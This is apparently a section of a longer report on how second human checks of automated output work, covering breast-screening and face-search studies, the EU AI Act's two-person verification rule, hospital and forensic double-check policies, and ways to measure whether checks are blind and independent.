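In breast screening, some programmes use software to replace or reduce the second reading instead of having two people check its output. The largest randomised comparison is the Swedish MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read most examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the scores and, on higher-risk images, the software's marks. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

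Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that readers in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44 percent fewer readings. Results from 2026 showed that slightly fewer cancers were found between screening rounds in the AI group, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers.

This is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it does not settle how two people should check a machine's output. Both readers of a high-risk examination knew that the software had rated it high, and the trial had no group in which the second reader did not know. Knowing the rating may have helped them by prompting a more careful look. The danger is greater in the low-risk examinations, because a single radiologist read each one knowing the software had rated it low, with no colleague to catch an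 oversight.

Arbitrators may also treat a machine's flag differently from a colleague's. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and a program each assessed the images, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. Dembrower and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that the discussion led to a recall for about 5 percent of the women whom only the program had flagged and about 14 percent of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22 percent of the first group had cancer, compared with about 3 percent of the second.

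About 1 in 100 of the software's flags led to a detected cancer, compared with about 1 in 200 of a lone radiologist's, although the arbitrators recalled far fewer of the software's cases. They seem to have required stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the software. Some of the cases they dismissed may have been cancers, but many of the software's flags may also have marked plainly harmless findings.

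The result should concern any unit that treats software as an independent second checker. If people settle every dispute and tend to side with other people, the software's findings count for less than a colleague's would. A unit could test for this by hiding whether a person or the software raised each flag.

### Comparing blind, open and joint checks of a machine

Three studies come close to testing which design works best on automated output. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), online participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. They saw an AI's prediction and, in some conditions, a second opinion from another person. This resembles an open check, in which the last person to decide sees both the machine's answer and a colleague's.

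The second opinion made people follow the AI's wrong predictions less often, but it also made them reject more of its correct ones. Accuracy did not change significantly, and people took longer. The results were the same when the researchers attributed the second opinion to another AI. Lu and colleagues think the main obstacle was disagreement on reviews the AI had judged correctly. The face search has the same problem, since most disagreements between its examiners concern true matches.

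In a further experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of randomly assigned groups.

Joint checks of machine output have given conflicting results. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with the help of a risk tool that some American courts have used. Some participants decided alone, and others agreed on an answer as a group in a chatroom. Groups followed the tool more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate.

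In the chat logs, groups used the tool's prediction as a starting point and sometimes to break ties when members disagreed, which may explain this result. Using the prediction this way defeats the purpose of checking the machine. If two examiners disagree about a match and settle it by pointing to the software's 94, they are using the software's answer to confirm itself.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that groups relied on the machine less than individuals did. Their 46 students worked alone or in groups of four, solving logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that gave 13 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Some groups talked before seeing the chatbot's answer and others talked afterwards. Discussion with other people improved results more than the chatbot did.

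The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why an answer is wrong, as the members of RAND's panel could, but nobody can prove that a defendant will not reoffend. The experiment by Natali and colleagues had only six groups, too few to show whether it is better to talk before or after seeing the machine's answer.

No published study appears to compare blind, open and joint second human checks of the same automated output. Such a study would need to vary separately whether the second checker knows the first checker's decision and whether they know the machine's answer. It would also need to include a group of pairs who check together, and to count the machine errors that both people miss.

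## Legal requirements, records and tests of independence

The European Union is about to require a second human check of some automated output. Article 14 of its AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the fifth paragraph deals with remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people, usually from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A police search that compares a still from a shop camera with a gallery of known faces probably counts. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody using such a system may act on an identification, or base a decision on it, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

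The rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial information site. An amending law postponed it in July 2026 but did not change the paragraph's wording.

### What Article 14(5) covers

The requirement applies when people act on a match, so the software may return the man with a score of 94, and an examiner may study him, before anyone else is involved. But calling the man's employer is presumably an action based on the identification, so two people should confirm the match before the detective does that.

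The software supplier is the first party responsible for making this happen. Under Article 14, it must either build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the user to put in place. For example, it could block the export of a match until two people have logged a confirmation, or instruct the police unit to run such a procedure itself.

The law requires a second person only for positive results, because nobody acts on the identification if the first examiner rejects the candidate. A unit that wants to comply with the least work will therefore send on only the confirmed matches, as Detroit does, so the second check will not be blind. Keeping it blind would take more work than the law requires.

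The two-person requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a police force apparently cannot exempt itself. One member state might therefore require two examiners to confirm a robbery suspect's identity while another requires only one. The rest of Article 14 still applies, including the requirement that whoever oversees the system can override its output.

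### Does "separately" mean blind?

The AI Act's recitals explain the reasons for its rules. Under *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the two people may come from one or more organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically.

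On the loosest reading, two different people each have to enter a confirmation, and the second can do so after a glance at the first one's notes. The recital's acceptance of automatic logs supports this reading, as do some officials' paraphrases of the law. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide for companies from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reproduces the article, but its version of the exemption refers to verification by "two separate persons", so that "separate" describes the people instead of the verification. That may be a slip in translation, but it changes the rule from how people check to how many people sign. Elsewhere the guide recommends a procedure for separate verification but does not address what the second person may know about the first person's check.

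A stricter reading requires each person to do the verification themselves, even if the second knows the first one's answer. *EU AI Act human oversight* is at least this strict, since it contrasts two people confirming independently with one person confirming and another countersigning. This reading would rule out a second examiner who only reads the file. It would probably also rule out a joint check with a single agreed decision, because the two people would have done one verification between them.

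On the strictest reading, the second person must not know the first decision. The best argument for this reading is the purpose of the rule, which the recital links to the significant consequences of an incorrect match. A second person who copies a wrong match does nothing to prevent them. However, the legislators could easily have written that neither person may know the other's decision, and they did not. Hiding the first decision also takes staff time, which a company could call an unnecessary burden.

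The best reading seems to be that the article requires two real verifications but not blindness, because "separately" describes how the people verify and nothing in the article limits what they know. Nobody can be sure yet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements are still to come, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A technical standard on logging and human oversight was also still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA.

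Even under the strictest reading, both people could see the machine's answer. The Act deals with that problem elsewhere in Article 14, by requiring suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. It does not mention anchoring on a colleague's verdict or social loafing, which matter at least as much for a second checker. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few, because the organisation using the system controls some causes of the bias, such as workload and the way an office is organised.

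The requirement that the second person have authority may prove more useful than it looks. In a book chapter summarised by Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink explains effective oversight under the Act in terms of the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A junior examiner who cannot contradict a senior colleague arguably lacks the authority that Article 14(5) requires, whether or not the check was blind.

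### Forensic, hospital and police rules

Other rules on second checks are no clearer about what the second person may know.

| Rule | Who must check | What the second checker may know |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people, before anyone acts on a match | Not stated, apart from the word "separately" |
| Detroit police, face searches | A second examiner and a supervisor, for each lead | Not stated, but only confirmed candidates arrive |
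| New York police, face searches | Other investigators and then a supervisor, for each possible match | Not stated |
| American fingerprint guidelines | A second examiner, for each identification | The laboratory decides, though standards documents recommend blinding in some circumstances |
| English hospital trusts, drips | Usually a second member of staff, in some trusts only for high-risk drugs | Varies by trust |

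Forensic standards come closest to settling whether a second check must be blind, because they at least discuss blinding. But laboratories still write their own procedures, so researchers have to read each one to learn what it requires. Neuman, Hong and colleagues (2022) collected the published procedures of 23 accredited American laboratories for *Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories*. They examined whether the procedures call for verifying only matches or other conclusions too, how often, and whether the verifier works blind.

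Hospital rules use the word "independent" more loosely than forensic rules do and often leave it undefined. Furniss, Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, studied drips at 16 hospital trusts in England. A 2007 national safety alert had recommended double-checking systems, such as an independent check, without explaining how to do one. Ten years later, the trusts' policies differed. Two allowed a single nurse to check most drips. Another required two people at every stage from the medicine cupboard to the bedside, which its staff admitted was not always practical. The second check was mandatory under some policies and expected "where possible" under others. Only one trust had a detailed appendix on what an independent double check involves.

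Stricter rules do not necessarily produce better checks. In the study by Furniss and colleagues, the trust with the most demanding rules for labelling drips broke its own procedures on 93 percent of drips, one of the highest rates. The study did not measure how well staff followed the rules on double checking, but a unit with a long protocol for second checks could have the same problem.

### What signatures and logs prove

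At one of the English trusts, nurses and managers disagreed about what a second signature meant. Under the policy, it was meant to confirm that the right patient was receiving the right drug at the correct pump settings. The nurses thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. An auditor counting signatures there would have counted checks of pump settings that the second nurse may never have made. The trust's pharmacists wanted to replace "second checker" with "second administrator" because they thought "checker" suggested a less important role that only confirms someone else's work.

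Incomplete records can also make correct work look wrong. Observers at another trust saw a 1,000 mg bottle of paracetamol running into a patient who had been prescribed 675 mg. The nurse had removed 325 mg beforehand, as was usual on that ward, and had not noted this on the bottle. About one drip in 20 in the study lacked a nurse's signature, but a missing signature does not prove that nobody gave or checked the drug.

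Several examiners can sign off on the same obvious mistake. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist who has testified in court on forensic evidence, describes an example in Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*. Three examiners at Rhode Island's state crime laboratory agreed that cartridge cases from a crime scene matched a particular gun, although the cases differed in features that all cases fired from the same gun must share. The later examiners knew the first one's conclusion, and Scurich blames this for the repeated error. It probably contributed, but one examiner looked at the items twice and missed the differences both times, so something about the items or the method may have misled people even without a colleague's influence. The three signatures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

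Logs are better than signatures because the signers do not write them, but their value depends on what the software records. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the Commission's original proposal required biometric systems to log when they were in use, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match and the identities of the two people who checked it. These entries would show that two named people pressed a button, but not whether the second had seen the first one's decision.

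A more useful log would record when the second examiner opened the file, whether the score was on the screen, when the examiner locked a decision and when they first opened the colleague's notes. If the examiner opened the notes before locking the decision, the check was not blind. Opening them afterwards does not prove that the check was blind, because the two examiners may have already discussed the case. Even a blind check is not necessarily independent.

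*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes the resulting choice for regulators between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and expensive experiments that measure how well people oversee a system. However, an organisation can run some cheap experiments on its own second checks.

### Seeded errors

Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove in a working office because often nobody knows what the unbiased right answer would have been. A *seeded error*, a known error placed among real cases, avoids this problem. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray software that can insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener notices.

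To test a second checker, a unit has to plant the first checker's mistake as well as the machine's. The coordinator could prepare 80 false matches and send half to second examiners with a colleague's "match" attached and half with no opinion attached. Suppose the second examiners pass 8 of the 40 that arrive without an opinion and 20 of the 40 that a colleague has apparently approved. Seeing the colleague's decision has then raised their miss rate from 20 to 50 percent. On the nuclear handbook's scale, that is a d of about 0.38, a little under high dependence. The test measures only this effect, and not the additional dependence that arises because some faces are hard for everyone.

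The planted errors have to be as hard to catch as real ones. If the coordinator planted only ordinary strangers, the examiners in the earlier lookalike example would appear to catch almost everything. A unit could make realistic planted errors by searching for a volunteer who is not in the database. Every candidate the software returns is then wrong, and the top ones will be lookalikes.

Planting errors in live work is also dangerous, because somebody may act on them. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which an AI system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose that a doctor should notice and correct. For this reason, it would allow the mode only in test environments. However, people who know they are in a test may check more carefully than usual.

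For *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018), Dutch police made up 21 cartridge-case comparisons and submitted them to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as real cases. This was a safer way to test people in live work because the police who sent in the cases knew they were fake and would not have arrested anyone on the results. In a face search, detectives could submit planted stills in the same way.

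All 53 conclusions drawn by the institute's examiners pointed in the right direction, which is reassuring, but the test was too small to rule out a substantial rate of false matches. Only 22 of the conclusions concerned cartridge cases from different guns, where a false match was possible. Examiners who declared a false match in 13 percent of such comparisons would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no such error in 22 independent tests. The programme also tested the institute's final conclusions on human comparisons, so it does not show what a second examiner contributed.

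Seeding errors to measure how well people check can change how well they check. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and seeded errors make them less rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on a website where people compete to label medical images. Participants labelled raw images, with no machine suggestion to check. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous blood cell. These were mixed with images with known answers, which were used to give participants feedback and determine their rewards. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images when half of the known images showed cancerous cells than when one in five did.

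In the running example, about one in 42 of the 830 confirmed matches is false. If the coordinator adds 50 planted false matches, the proportion rises to about one in 13. Examiners who notice this may reject more matches, including true ones, and their results will overstate how well they worked before the seeding began. A unit that plans to seed permanently may welcome the extra vigilance, but a unit that wants to measure its ordinary checks should plant few errors, spread the test over months and probably give feedback only at the end.

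### Blind re-checks of a sample

A unit that uses open checks can have another examiner judge some of the same cases blind. The coordinator draws a random sample of files that have already had an open check, removes both decisions, and adds the photographs to the examiners' ordinary queue as if they were new searches. Nobody should receive a case they have already worked on.

Suppose the open second examiners rejected 3 percent of the 830 matches that their colleagues had confirmed. The coordinator sends 200 of the 830 to blind examiners, who reject 24, or 12 percent, which is about what two independent examiners in this example would produce. The open examiners had rejected only about 6 of the same 200. The difference of 18 is strong evidence that the open examiners were going along with the first decision. Because both checks covered the same cases, the difference can't be due to one set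 being harder, as it could be if the unit compared blind checks in one year with open checks in another.

About 20 of the 24 rejections would be true matches that the blind examiners got wrong, so the gap does not show that the open checks let many false matches through. To learn which rejections were right, the unit needs better evidence on the disputed cases, such as a second photograph of the candidate or proof that he was elsewhere.

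A small gap can also be misleading. Blind and open examiners may reject the same number of matches because seeing the first decision makes no difference, or because they all had the same training and confirm the same lookalikes. Those 200 files would also contain only about five false matches, too few to estimate how often second examiners miss them.

### Disagreement rates

Most organisations already hold the figures to calculate how often second checkers disagree with first checkers, and a rate near zero deserves attention. Scurich cites a prominent firearm examiner who testified in 2023 that he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first in more than 50 years of practice. He had presumably seen at least 500 cases, and if second examiners disagreed in only one case in 100, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 500 cases would be less than 1 percent.

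If two checkers with the same error rate work independently on yes-or-no cases, and errors are rare, they disagree about twice as often as each one errs. A disagreement rate of one in 1,000 would therefore require each checker to be wrong only about once in 2,000 cases. If a unit's examiners make more mistakes than that on cases with known answers but almost never disagree at work, that is good evidence that the second check is a rubber stamp.

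Near-total agreement can have innocent explanations. If most cases are easy, two careful people will nearly always agree. Disagreements can also be resolved before anyone records them, for example when the second examiner asks the first to look at the chin again and the first withdraws the match. The check worked, but the file shows either no match or two people in agreement. A unit should count returned and withdrawn files as disagreements.

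A normal-looking disagreement rate is weak evidence of independence by itself, and managers who set a target for disagreement would encourage careless rejections. Seeing who disagrees with whom is more informative. If junior examiners reject 12 percent of one another's matches but only 1 percent of their supervisor's, the supervisor may be better at the job or may be harder to contradict. Seeding errors under the supervisor's name would help to distinguish these explanations.

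### Time per check

*EU AI Act human oversight* describes approving every output in seconds, at high volume, as rubber-stamping, because nobody can interpret the output at that speed. Review time is the easiest of these measures to collect, since the software can log it without extra work by the examiners.

Average checking times can hide skimming. If a careful comparison takes four minutes and the second examiner gives a quarter of the files only five seconds each, the average is still about three minutes, which looks like an experienced person working a little faster than the first examiner. Yet skimming on that scale doubles the number of false matches that pass, as the section on open checking showed. A manager should therefore look at the spread of times. Two clear signs of rubber-stamping are a cluster of files checked in less time than the photographs take to load and a second examiner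 who spends no longer on blurred stills than on sharp ones.

A short check can be a good one, since an examiner may need only ten seconds to see that the robber has a neck tattoo and the candidate does not. A quick confirmation is more worrying than a quick rejection, because the examiner should compare every visible feature before confirming a match.

A long check can still be a poor one. An examiner may leave the file open during a phone call, and will soon learn to do so on purpose if managers discipline people for working too fast. Even the time an examiner actually spends looking can be misleading, as it was in the circuit-board experiment.

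### Estimating the errors that both checkers missed

Two blind checks of the same material can also be used to estimate how many errors both people missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose two people check the same machine results without seeing each other's work. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 25, including 20 that the first also found. Together they have found 30 + 25 − 20 = 35 different errors.

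1. The second checker found 20 of the 30 errors that the first had found, or two thirds.
2. If the second checker is equally good at finding the errors that the first did not find, the second checker's 25 are also two thirds of all the errors.
3. The estimated total is therefore 25 ÷ 2/3, which is the same as 30 × 25 / 20 = 37.5.
4. The checkers have found 35, so about 2.5 errors remain.

The estimate is rough because, with counts this small, chance alone could put the number of remaining errors anywhere from zero to about six. The unit must also remove false alarms from the counts before making the estimate, and in a face search it may not know which rejections were correct.

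An open check violates the important assumption in step 2, because the second checker finds the errors the first one marked by reading the file. If the second checker sees 30 marks, approves 28 and adds 2, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 28, or about 32.1. The two have found 32 different errors, so almost none seem to remain. But the overlap is large only because the second checker agreed with the marks, and the result would be much the same whether the set contained 33 errors or 60. If second checkers record only the errors they add, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

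The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If the set in the blind example contained another 20 errors that no human could spot, both people would find the same errors as before, and the estimated total would still be 37.5, although the true total would be 20 higher. The estimate is also too low, by a smaller amount, when the errors are hard but not impossible to spot. The table applies the estimate to the running example, in which each examiner rejects 80 of the 100 false matches.

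| Situation | Both reject | Estimated total | Estimated to have passed both | Actually passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, independent errors | 64 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind, with 20 close lookalikes | 73 | 87.7 | 0.7 | 13 |
| Open, second examiner copies every decision | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The estimate of remaining errors is lowest when the second check adds nothing. With lookalikes, the formula estimates that fewer than one false match gets through when 13 actually do, even though the examiners work perfectly blind. The formula can also overestimate the remaining errors. If one checker is good at spotting wrong names and the other at spotting wrong dates, they will catch few of the same errors, and the estimate will be much too high.

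A unit that sends its second examiner only the confirmed matches cannot use the method, because the second examiner never sees the errors that the first one caught. Article 14(5) permits this arrangement, so an organisation could comply with the law and still have no data to estimate the errors its checks miss.

Seeded errors can test the estimate itself. If the coordinator plants 40 false matches and the two examiners' results give an estimated total of 33, the method underestimates the number of errors of that difficulty. The unit should then treat its estimate for the real errors as a minimum.
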